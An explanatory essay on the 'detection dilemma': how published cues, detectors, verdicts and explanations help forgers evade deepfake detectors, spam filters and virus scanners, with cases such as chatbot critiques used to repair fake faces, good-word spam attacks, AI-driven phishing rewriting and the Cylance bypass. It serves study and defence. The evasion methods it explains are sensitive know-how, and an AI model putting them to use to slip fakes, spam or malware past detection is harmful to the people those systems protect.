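# Dual-use detection: how knowledge that identifies fake media can also help to make it

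## How a detector can help the person it is meant to catch

Dual-use detection is the problem that knowledge used to recognise fakes can also help people make better ones. A "dual-use" technology has both beneficial and harmful applications. A forgery test measures some difference between genuine and fake items, and anyone who learns what the difference is can try to remove it. The problem is older than computers, and today it affects spam filters, virus scanners and the programs that journalists and online platforms use to find deepfakes, which are images, video or sound of people made or altered with machine learning. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) named the deepfake version the "detection dilemma", meaning that the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can circumvent it.

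Art forgery is a simple example. In *Ultra-Violet Rays and Their Use in the Examination of Works of Art*, published by the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, the museum's curator Rorimer (1931) explained that most artists' materials glow under ultraviolet light, each in its own way, and that the glow changes with age, so old substances tend to look different from new ones. Decades later the American forger Ken Perenyi knew that antique varnish glows green under an ultraviolet lamp. According to the magazine Artful Living, he mixed modern varnish with varnish salvaged from paintings of about the right age so that his own pictures would glow convincingly.

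Perenyi could have learned the sign without reading Rorimer. He has said that he learned the forensics of old paintings in his twenties, while working for a restorer and a frame maker. By then the sign was common knowledge in the trade. The American Institute for Conservation's *The forger learned the forensics of paintings while working for a conservator* repeats his remark as a sobering thought for anyone who takes young people into a studio.

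### Cues, scores and thresholds

A detector is a program or procedure that labels an item as genuine or fake or, for email and software, as harmless or harmful. Rorimer's lamp and his eye for colour together served as a detector. Every detector relies on at least one cue, a measurable difference between genuine items and fakes. For marble sculpture, the cue was colour under the lamp, where freshly cut marble appeared a uniform, intense purple and old marble looked mottled and whitish.

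Detection software measures cues in an item, combines the measurements into a single score (say, from 0 for surely genuine to 1 for surely fake), and labels the item "fake" if the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. Most deepfake detectors are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers set these values by running the program on labelled examples and correcting them until the program labels the examples correctly. Nobody picks the cues by hand, and the people who trained the detector often cannot say exactly what they are. A defender who hands over the program can therefore reveal a cue without having known about it.

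Lowering a detector's threshold for labelling an item as fake raises both its detection rate, the share of fakes it labels as fake, and its false alarm rate, the share of genuine items it wrongly labels as fake. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, measured both rates for Hive's commercial deepfake detector. They tested it on 100 manipulated faces, 20 made with each of five methods, and 1,000 genuine portraits from a public collection of photographs. They set one threshold to give a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and another to give a rate of 10 per cent.

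| Threshold | Fakes flagged, out of 100 | Genuine photographs flagged, out of 1,000 | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85 | 10 | 85% | 1% |
| Loose | 94 | 100 | 94% | 10% |

The looser setting finds nine more fakes but wrongly flags ninety more genuine items. Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate depends on how common fakes are, but the share of flags that are correct does. If a platform runs the strict setting over a million items, of which 100 are fake, it will flag about 85 fakes and about 10,000 genuine items, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be right. Leibowicz and colleagues made the same point about video platforms in 2021, when they estimated that there were millions of genuine videos for every synthetic one. An operator in that position has good reason to choose a strict threshold, which is easier for a forger to evade.

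Researchers often want one figure that does not depend on the threshold, and the usual one is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold slides from its strictest setting to its loosest, and the AUC is the area beneath the line. There is a plainer way to read it. Draw one fake and one genuine item at random, and the AUC is the probability that the fake receives the higher score, counting a tie as half:

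AUC = P(score of fake > score of genuine) + ½ · P(scores equal)

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. A detector with an AUC of 0 is always wrong, so reversing its verdicts would make it perfect. The two rows of the table are enough to estimate the Hive detector's AUC on these images. Because the detection rate can never fall as the threshold loosens, the AUC must be at least 0.09 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.94, or about 0.92, and at most about 0.99. That is a good score, but it is a poor guide to a forger's chances against a particular service, because he only has to get under the one threshold that the service uses.

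### Four things a defender can reveal

A defender can let out the cue, the trained detector, the detector's verdicts on submitted items, or its reasons for those verdicts.

An attacker who knows a cue used to detect fakes can check his own work for it and correct whatever he has the skill to correct. Both research papers and advice to the public reveal such cues. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of how well people recognise fake faces, classifies the visual flaws left by particular generators, which are programs that produce synthetic images, video, sound or text. Training with this taxonomy made people more accurate, and training on the flaws of one specific generator worked better than general training. The more specific list is presumably also more useful to a developer who wants to fix that generator. A published detection method is harder to exploit when its inventors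 withhold the trained parameters because, as Leibowicz and colleagues point out, only actors with data, computing power and research skill can then rebuild the detector.

An attacker with full access, which computer scientists often call white-box access, has the trained detector itself, including its internal parameters. The attacker can then test any number of fakes in private and use the parameters to calculate which small changes to an item would lower its score. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) adds that the training data, if it comes with the program, shows which kinds of fake the detector was not trained on. The paper also warns that an attacker could take apart a detector released as a downloadable app.

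An attacker who sees only a detector's verdicts has query access, or black-box access, meaning that he can submit items and see the results but cannot see inside the detector. He can submit altered versions of one fake until a version passes. Leibowicz and colleagues estimate that this defeats a detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy after 1,000 variations on average. They treat each variation as an independent draw with one chance in a thousand of passing, so the expected number of tries is 1/0.001 and the chance of success within the first thousand is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 63 per cent. Real variations are not independent. If the cue the detector relies on survives small changes to the picture, it may well survive all thousand of them, but an attacker who sees a numerical score can tell which changes help and may need far fewer. The figure is best taken as an illustration. The attacker also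 does not need a service that invites submissions, because a platform reveals its verdict when it puts a warning label on a post or removes it at once.

When a detector gives reasons for judging an image fake, an attacker can learn what is wrong with it and where, and use the reasons as a list of repairs. Kim and colleagues asked the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini to assess manipulated faces and give reasons, then passed the reasons back as faults to correct. Before the repairs, deepfake detectors caught an average of 66 per cent of the faces at a strict threshold. Afterwards they caught 1 per cent of the faces that ChatGPT had repaired and none of those repaired by Gemini.

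It is less certain how much of that collapse the reasons explain. The researchers also wrote one instruction from the complaints that recurred across many pictures and used it unchanged on every face. This brought the average detection rate down to 3 per cent with ChatGPT and 2 per cent with Gemini, so criticism of the individual picture added very little, though there was hardly room for it to add more. Qwen, a family of image-editing models from the Chinese company Alibaba, provides better evidence that naming the faults matters. When the researchers told two versions of Qwen only to reproduce each picture, the average detection rates stayed at 57 and 58 per cent. With the fixed list of faults, they dropped to 6 and 13 per cent. The main results include no such control for ChatGPT or Gemini, and Kim and colleagues observe that ChatGPT's edits come closer to redrawing the face, so some of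 its success may have nothing to do with the criticism.

The repairs fixed flaws that a chatbot had pointed out, but they were also effective against detectors that had not been used to make them. This is an example of transfer, in which an attack built against one detector also works on another. Transfer is likely when two detectors rely on similar cues, as they probably do if their developers trained them on similar fakes. An attacker with no access to the detector he wants to beat can therefore practise on a different one.

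A forger who removes one sign of forgery may leave another. In ARCA's *Q&A with Ken Perenyi* (2013), Perenyi recalls taking up forgery at 18 after a friend gave him a book about Han van Meegeren, the Dutch painter who sold fake Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s. Examiners at the time tested a painting's age by swabbing it with alcohol and pressing a heated needle into the paint, which stays soft for years. Van Meegeren hardened his paint with Bakelite, an early plastic, so the test did not expose his forgeries. But according to *Han van Meegeren*, the Winterthur museum's account of the case, laboratory instruments now identify Bakelite easily, and no other forger is known to have used it. In 2009, scientists found no modern pigments in a painting at London's Courtauld Gallery. A later analysis found Bakelite, so the painting is now attributed to van Meegeren.

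Repairing the faces left traces too. Hive also sells a detector for images that are entirely AI-generated, and at the strict threshold it flagged none of the 100 original fakes. After one version of Qwen had repaired them with the fixed list, it flagged 96. The more polished commercial systems left fainter traces. At the strict threshold, the same detector flagged only 9 of the faces that Gemini had repaired from its own criticism, though it flagged 73 at the loose threshold.

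### Deliberate use and incidental improvement

A cue can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Developers of generators want sharper hair, more even lighting and steadier video because their customers do, and a generator that gets these things right no longer makes the mistakes that older detectors relied on. The detection rate then falls just as it would if a forger had studied the detector. Here, "deliberate use" means drawing on a cue, a detector, its verdicts or its reasons to get fakes past detection, while "incidental improvement" means that a cue disappears because developers improved their generators for other reasons.

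Incidental loss is well documented. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which evaluates a detection system that its operators keep retraining, cites long-run studies in which detectors trained on fakes from before 2023 do worse on fakes from 2024 and 2025. Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar material when no cue has vanished and nobody is trying to evade them. Leibowicz and colleagues report results from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition that Facebook funded in 2020 with a prize fund of one million dollars. The entry that ranked first on videos made by Facebook was right about 83 per cent of the time. On videos from the platform's users, who had not made them to defeat a detector, it was right about 57 per cent of the time and ranked 905th. The best entry on the users' videos was right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

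Whether secrecy could have helped a detector depends on why it failed. If a forger corrected a cue because he had read about it, secrecy might have kept the cue useful for longer. If the generator improved for other reasons, or the fakes were of a kind that the detector's developers had never collected, hiding the detector would have changed nothing. Leibowicz and colleagues accept that even a detector whose existence no outsider suspects will perform poorly on types of fake that were missing from its training.

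Many real cases will mix deliberate and incidental use. Leibowicz and colleagues describe an imaginary researcher who uses every public detector to train a generator that beats them all, a student who builds the researcher's code into a free video editor, and a teenage bully who makes fakes with the editor. The bully has never heard of the detectors, but it would be a mistake to count his fakes as incidental, because the question is whether the person who shaped the tool used the detectors deliberately, and the researcher did. Such cases also make deliberate use hard to prove from the outside, since a falling detection rate looks the same whether the use was deliberate or incidental. Proving it takes other evidence, such as a forger's own account of what he knew, or an experiment like the one with Qwen, in which the same editing tool works with and without a list of faults.

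When does publishing a way to detect fakes help forgers more than the people trying to catch them? When does it make no difference because the cue was already disappearing? How much can secrecy help in either case?

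## Spam filters and the words that get past them

Spammers and the programmers who filter their mail have fought over the same cues for more than twenty years. Much of this happened in public, so email is a good place to see how publishing a cue harms the defender. Early filters used handwritten rules, such as blocking any message that began "Dear Friend". In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) recalled spending six months on rules like these. The last few per cent of spam proved very hard to recognise, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail, so he let the computer find the cues instead.

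Graham's program counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. From the counts it gave each word a probability that a message containing it was spam. In his mail "sexy" came out at 0.99 and "describe" at 0.01. The web code for bright red, "ff0000", turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. When a message arrives, the program takes the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

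P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

The filter treats a message as spam if P, the estimated probability that the message is spam, is above 0.9. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones.

The same rule is easier to follow as a sum. Each word adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). A word at 0.99 adds about 4.6, a word at 0.01 subtracts about 4.6, and the threshold of 0.9 becomes about 2.2. Programmers call this method Bayesian filtering, after Bayes' rule for combining evidence. In this form, it amounts to a list of weights and a threshold.

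A spammer can get past a filter that adds up word scores by padding a message with harmless words. Suppose the filter counts every word and blocks mail that scores 2 or above, and a spam message scores 5.5. If each harmless word subtracts 0.5, seven added words bring the score down to 2, and the filter still blocks the message. An eighth brings it to 1.5, and the message passes with its sales pitch unchanged. A spammer who knew of words that subtract 1 each would need only four.

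### How many words it takes

In 2005 Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* measured this weakness on two realistic filters, trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. One was a naive Bayes filter, which, like Graham's, weighs each word separately. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all the weights together to best fit the labels. Lowd and Meek set both to a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, which is high partly because the volunteers mislabelled some messages. They then counted the words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

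| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated guesses, no feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The top row overstates how easy the attack was. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers already used them so often. Words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better, but how well they worked depended on the source of the ordinary English. With words from old Reuters news articles, a spammer needed 112 words against the naive Bayes filter but 735 against the maximum entropy filter. The best source against the maximum entropy filter was a word list from Usenet, an early network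 of discussion groups. A spammer with no feedback would not have known which source to pick.

When nobody was attacking it, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes, but it was much easier to beat by testing. It relied heavily on a few words. The word it counted as the strongest sign of legitimate mail supplied 63 per cent of the weight needed to disguise a typical blocked message, compared with 13 per cent for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100 per cent more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

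To test which words get past a filter, a spammer has to see how it treats his messages, and he may not be able to. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming describes attacking POPFile, a filter he worked on. When he added random words to messages and had no feedback, 0.04 per cent of them got through. He then added a tracking image, which tells the sender when somebody opens the message, and after sending 10,000 messages to one user he had a small set of words that worked. He concluded that cutting off feedback defeats such attacks, which seems right for a filter on one person's computer. Cutting it off is harder at a free webmail service, where a spammer can open an account and see which folder his messages land in.

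In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied filters of this kind that check only whether each word is present. They proved that it can be computationally intractable to find out whether a given word ever affects the verdict. But they also proved that a spammer can always get a message past the filter without knowing this, using at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries needed grows only moderately with the size of the vocabulary. Keeping a filter's weights secret therefore doesn't stop a spammer who can test messages against it.

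In Lowd and Meek's experiments, the typical disguise was much better than that guarantee, and half were within 17 per cent of the best possible. With 23,000 words to choose from, the method needed a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With only the 1,000 most common words, it needed 25,000 and 10,000. The method failed to start in 16 per cent of runs against one filter and 28 per cent against the other, though Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually try again with a different pair of messages.

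Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a large provider's filter, but think even 10,000 may be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. A provider can make testing harder by limiting queries. Adding random errors to the filter's verdicts helps less, since the spammer can repeat each test and average the answers.

### Retraining, and a game that does not settle

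The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. Their tested word lists cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63 or 87 per cent, depending on the list, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by over 99 per cent. After they added disguised spam to the training data, both filters blocked about as much of it as they had blocked of ordinary spam before the attack. However, the spam in the final test used the same word lists as the new training data, so the experiment shows only that a list stops working once filters are retrained on it. Lowd and Meek did not test the retrained filters against a new list, and they say they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can search.

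A filter could also be designed to account for the disguise in advance. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game in which the spammer gains something from every message that gets through but loses something with every change he makes to it. He makes the changes that get the message through with the smallest loss, or none if the loss would exceed the gain. Given an innocent-looking message, their filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into exactly that one, and counts their probability towards a verdict of spam.

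The researchers compared an ordinary naive Bayes filter with one prepared for a spammer's changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481, while the prepared filter missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the prepared one 164. These results depend on the spammer and the filter knowing each other's costs, and on the spammer behaving exactly as the filter expects. Lowd and Meek objected that a real spammer rarely knows the filter perfectly.

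Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and the version where spammers added words never settled. Harmless words that spammers overused became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. Once the words no longer signalled spam, spammers went back to them. The filter's performance swung between two values.

Retraining a filter also carries a risk, because spammers write part of the training data. If they fill their messages with ordinary words, the filter learns to treat those words as suspicious. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which adding common English words to spam reduced the share of flagged messages that were actually spam from 84 to 67 per cent. The computer scientist Blaine Nelson found that an attacker who controls 1 per cent of the training messages can make a statistical filter unusable. This helps the attacker indirectly, by making the filter so unreliable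 that its users may switch it off.

### Did publication ruin SpamAssassin?

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter that volunteers have developed since 2001. It scores each message using many tests, which anyone can download and read. The filter still works, which suggests that publishing a cue does not destroy it.

*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), by SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason, traces what happened to one of the filter's rules after it was made public. The rule recognised a pattern in the hidden text that separates the parts of an email, and it matched 17 per cent of the project's spam and none of its legitimate mail. A contributor proposed it publicly in May 2004, and it went out in a full release that September. Its hit rate stayed about the same for the four months before the release and declined slowly afterwards. In May 2005 it was still catching a good portion of spam.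 Mason guessed that this was because many spammers used pirated copies of commercial spamming software and could not get updates, and because SpamAssassin was probably a less tempting target than the filters of AOL, then a very large mail provider.

Mason chose a very successful rule to make a point, though. Another contributor, Loren Wilton, gave a different account in Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*. He recalled that developers could discuss how a rule worked without harming it, and that the rules in every installed copy stayed effective. But when somebody posted the text of a rule to the users' mailing list, it lost about 80 per cent of its effectiveness, usually within 16 hours, and was almost useless within a week. Sometimes it recovered a few months later, much as abandoned words do in the game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated. Wilton gives no measurements and found the pattern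 strange. One possible explanation is that a posting draws a spammer's attention to a single rule, whereas a release contains a great many and does not show which of them is currently working against him.

Keeping a filter secret did not clearly work better. AOL had a secret system that compared incoming mail with fingerprints of known spam. When spammers began adding random text, which changes a message's fingerprint, SpamAssassin's developers assumed the spammers were responding to public fingerprinting tools. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, the developers later saw a spamming program's manual, which gave AOL's system as the reason for the feature. They think spammers had worked out the system by trial and error, perhaps with test accounts. They also argue that outside testers often find faults in rules that looked excellent to their inventors,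 and that secret rules never get that scrutiny.

Mason accepted that openness had a drawback, but argued that how long a rule lasts matters less if developers can publish a new one quickly. At one time a script wrote new rules from freshly collected spam every four hours, though that ruleset is no longer active, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *The "sought" ruleset*. Publication shortened the life of some rules but did not ruin the filter. The project's volunteers released version 4.0.2 in August 2025 and, according to Apache SpamAssassin, still update the rules continuously.

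### A different filter for every reader

Graham also wanted each user's filter to learn from that user's own mail, so that a spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked still wouldn't know which words would help a message reach each of a million strangers. Graham received a lot of mail containing "Lisp", the name of a programming language, and no spam that did, so for him the word worked as "a kind of password". One spam message got through his filter because by chance it mentioned several programming languages and the name of his friend Morris. He pointed out that it would probably have been blocked for anyone who did not program and had no friend by that name.

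With this arrangement, the method is public but the data are private and differ from person to person, so no single leak exposes everybody. A spammer who uses 10,000 queries on one mailbox learns how to reach only that mailbox. It also helps if people use different filters. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu made 1,000 copies of one spam message, each with 100 common English words added. The SpamBayes filter labelled 943 of them legitimate, while another filter, CRM114, let none through at any of the word counts they tried. Graham-Cumming notes that critics faulted the test because its messages carried very little of the header information that filters normally use. Still, an attack that transfers so badly is a poor choice for somebody who mails millions of people, and Wittel and Wu warned that a "mono-culture" of identical filters would be easier to attack.

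Variety among filters protects less against an attacker who targets one person. He can look up where the victim works and who her colleagues are, then use words that her filter associates with legitimate mail. Personal filters also need enough labelled mail from each person. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everybody because each Hotmail volunteer had labelled too few messages, so their word counts apply to shared filters and probably overstate the danger to personal ones.

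### Signals that cost something to fake

Spammers can easily change their words. Graham suspected in 2002 that they would find it harder to disguise the route their mail took, and defenders have since come to rely on that kind of evidence. SpamAssassin's developers give the example of spam sent through hijacked home computers. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, publishes a list of such machines. A spammer who reads the list gains little, because he still has to find other machines.

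Sender authentication extends this to the sender's name. A domain owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (a standard called SPF) and add a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, ties these checks to the address that the reader sees and lets the domain owner specify what receiving providers should do with mail that fails. All three are public, but knowing how a signature works does not help anyone forge one without the secret key. Spammers can register a domain and sign their mail correctly, but they cannot easily give the new domain a good reputation, meaning a record of mail that recipients wanted, and complaints will soon spoil any reputation it gets. It is easier to break into a genuine account and use the reputation its owner has built up.

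Large providers have turned these signals into requirements for senders. Since February 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail and keep complaints low, and Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer Outlook service in May 2025. Gmail counts anyone who sends it about 5,000 messages a day as a bulk sender. The requirements are public. The trade blog Spam Resource, which publishes the *ISP Deliverability Guide* (2026), updates its advice on reaching Gmail inboxes and has a compliance guide covering Microsoft, Apple, Gmail and Yahoo. The providers keep their trained content filters private, including the weights and thresholds.

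Those content filters now have to screen text that costs almost nothing to write. In 2005, Lowd and Meek warned that a spammer could hide a list of good words by having a language model turn it into sentences. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) reported that Google had sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime operation over its use of AI, including Google's own model. TheMailer, a phishing kit (software for sending fraudulent mail) that costs $6,000, descends more directly from the 2005 attacks. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the kit tests messages against spam filters, has chatbots rewrite the ones that fail, and strips out signs of machine writing. Its buyers can therefore query filters without understanding the weights behind them.

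The Russian security site SecurityLab reported in July 2026 that padding a message with extra text had fooled an AI mail filter, and that spammers had used the same trick in the 2000s (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых*). Padding has also beaten a classifier for malicious software.

It is less clear how much better the average attack has become. In October, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) relayed a warning from Proofpoint, an email security company, that AI-written phishing evades familiar signals. Proofpoint had a commercial interest in the warning, since the article also presented its product, which tries to judge a message by its intent. In December, Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* called the reality "much sloppier" than the warnings.

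Judging a message by its intent is sensible because a fraudulent message has to ask for something. Graham expected filters to reduce spam to a bland greeting and a link, so that the verdict would depend on the link. A chatbot can now surround that link with several warm, plausible paragraphs, but the victim still has to click on it, and it still has to lead to a site the criminal controls.

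## Virus scanners and the services that test malware against them

A large mail provider runs its filter on its own computers, so a spammer can see the verdicts without having a copy of the program. Antivirus companies instead sell their virus scanners, which check files for malicious software (malware), to anyone who will pay, and much of the scanning happens on the customer's machine. A malware author can buy a copy, disconnect the computer from the internet and test his files for as long as he likes. The company cannot limit these tests, as a webmail service can, or know that they happened.

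The law professor Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compared a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but the next one walks around it. He imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently when tried. It would be foolish to experiment with only one copy, but someone with many copies can try each way in turn and publish the one that works, as video game players post their solutions online.

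### What a scanner gives away

The traditional way to recognise malware is signature scanning. A signature is a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, that analysts have found in known malware and do not expect to find in harmless programs. Antivirus companies send new signatures to their customers, whose scanners search each file for them. Signatures seldom flag harmless files, but analysts can write one only after the malware has been discovered, so signatures do not protect its first victims. Anyone who extracts a signature from the scanner also learns which part of the file to change to avoid detection.

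Malware authors often don't need to study how a scanner works to evade it. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber, reports that changing a single byte of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, stopped more than half of the scanning products on the market from recognising it.

One product that did recognise it, made by the BlackBerry-owned company Cylance, used a learned classifier. It works like a statistical spam filter, except that it scores files on many measured properties, called features. It can catch malware that nobody has seen before, and in principle it can go for years without an update. But every copy contains all the features and weights, though in a form that is harder to read than a list of signatures. Someone who works out what the weights mean may learn how to disguise almost any malware, not just the one piece that a signature would help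 them disguise.

### Testing services that share files, and services that promise not to

Malware authors usually want to get past many scanners at once, but buying and updating them all is tedious. VirusTotal's *How it works* describes a public website, free for non-commercial use, that runs each submitted file through more than 70 antivirus scanners. The site shows the label each scanner assigns, which sometimes names the malware family. These results can help an ordinary user judge a suspicious attachment, but they can also show the attachment's author which scanners detect it.

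When users uploaded a file to VirusTotal, they got a report from several scanners, and VirusTotal gave antivirus companies new samples to help them improve their products. It still shares results with the companies whose scanners it uses, and qualified paying customers can search the collection and download harmful files for study. A criminal who tests malware there may therefore get a clean report but also give defenders a sample before he releases it.

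VirusTotal also sells a confidential service. According to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, the service keeps a file within the customer's organisation and usually deletes it after 24 hours. It runs the file in isolated test machines and analyses it in several other ways, but leaves out the antivirus companies' verdicts, so a customer who wants those verdicts from VirusTotal has to give up confidentiality for that file.

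From at least 2009 until 2016, Ruslans Bondars, who lived in Riga, ran Scan4You, a service that criminals paid to test their files against antivirus software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* contrasts it with legitimate scanning services, which tell users that they share data with the antivirus community. Scan4You told users that they could upload files anonymously and promised not to share information about those files. VirusTotal was free, so the fact that people paid for Scan4You is good evidence that VirusTotal's data sharing hinders malware authors.

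One Scan4You customer tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from US shops, costing one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. He connected Scan4You directly to his toolkit so users could test their malware without visiting the website.

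In May 2018 a jury convicted Bondars of two conspiracy charges and one count of computer intrusion. He faced up to 35 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That September the judge sentenced him to 14 years and found that the losses totaled $20.5 billion, far more than the losses tied to the two customers above. Officials said only that the service had "at least thousands" of users. Dark Reading's *'Scan4you' Operator Gets 14-Year Sentence* (2018) put the number at 30,000 or more.

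Demand for these services continued after Scan4You closed. In May 2025, as part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against cybercrime, police took down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* called one of the largest services of its kind in the world. According to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, the authorities seized AVCheck's domain on 27 May along with Crypt.guru, Cryptor.live and Cryptor.biz. The names of those three refer to "crypting", the use of software to disguise malware from scanners. *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the usual sequence, in which criminals disguised their malware, tested it on AVCheck or a similar service, and deployed it only when it passed.

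The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reported that the authorities had seized the four domains and the server behind them, and had linked the services to known ransomware groups, which extort money by locking up victims' files. The Dutch police said they aimed to make malware attacks more difficult, which is a realistic goal. A well-funded gang can still buy the scanners and set up its own test machines, but closing a shared service hurts criminals who can't do that or would rather pay somebody else to do it.

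### The Cylance case

In 2019 Skylight's researchers showed how much an outsider could learn from one copy of Cylance's scanner. The product contained an encrypted copy of its classifier, but the scanner had to decrypt it on the customer's machine, so the researchers found the key there too. The classifier measured 7,000 features of each file and combined them into one score, which the product expressed on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless.

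A second mechanism could override that score for a few dozen listed families of programs, including a popular online game. The researchers guessed that the scanner had wrongly flagged the game, that Cylance had added an exception, and that later training had taught the classifier itself to favour files resembling the game. If they were right, the weakness began as an attempt to reduce false alarms.

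Researchers got malware past Cylance's antivirus by adding text from a game's program file, without changing what the malware did. This was a good word attack applied to programs instead of email. The score of their altered copy of Mimikatz rose from −852 to 999. A refined version of the method got 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54 per cent) labelled harmless. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gave an earlier figure of over 83 per cent.

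BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed how serious this was, replying that it was not a "universal bypass" and that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". But the researchers had run altered malware on virtual machines protected by the product, and nothing stopped it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that Cylance disguised 50 per cent of files in its own internal testing. The center, which coordinates responses to software flaws, concluded that an attacker would need little effort at that rate.

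In response, Cylance added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop that attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" still let attackers evade the model. It also thought that Skylight's method would probably work on other companies' machine-learning classifiers, and advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside them.

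Skylight published its findings on 18 July without giving Cylance time to prepare a fix, though it held back some details. By 21 July Cylance had fixed the part of its scoring that ran on its own servers, and it planned to update customers' machines over the following days. On 7 September Skylight released the added text itself and reported that it still worked against the home edition. The publicity got the business product repaired within days, but releasing the text also gave attackers a way to get malware past the home edition, which Cylance had not repaired.

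A signature is easy to evade, but the company can quickly write another, and the disguise helps only one piece of malware. Defeating the classifier took expert work, but the same added text then disguised hundreds of unrelated files. Skylight's researchers, who had often beaten scanners before, wrote that their earlier methods had needed time and skill for every file. They added that repairing a broken model takes a lot of resources.

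### Why a cue is a poor secret

An old rule in computer security dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. The users instead keep the key secret, which is a number they choose themselves. Bellovin and Bush (2002) quote the rule in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* to support their argument that open discussion exposes weaknesses that a system's inventors missed.

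*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a method. People can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. If they choose keys at random, they can also calculate how hard a key is to guess. A key of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and each additional bit doubles the number.

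The cues a virus scanner uses to detect malware are harder to protect than a cryptographic key. Every copy of the product uses the same cues, so a leak in one place exposes customers everywhere. The company cannot replace a cue with a random one, as it could with a key, because the new cue must also distinguish malware from harmless programs, and there may not be many that do. Nor can anyone calculate in advance how long a cue will take to find. Encrypting the classifier does not make the cues as secure as a key, since the scanner has to decrypt it on a computer that the attacker may own.

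A company could try giving each customer a classifier trained on a different random selection of features, which would act somewhat like the key to a cipher. But classifiers trained on the same files are likely to pick up similar cues, so malware that fools one would often fool another. Graham's personal spam filters had a better source of variety, because different people receive different mail.

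### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides

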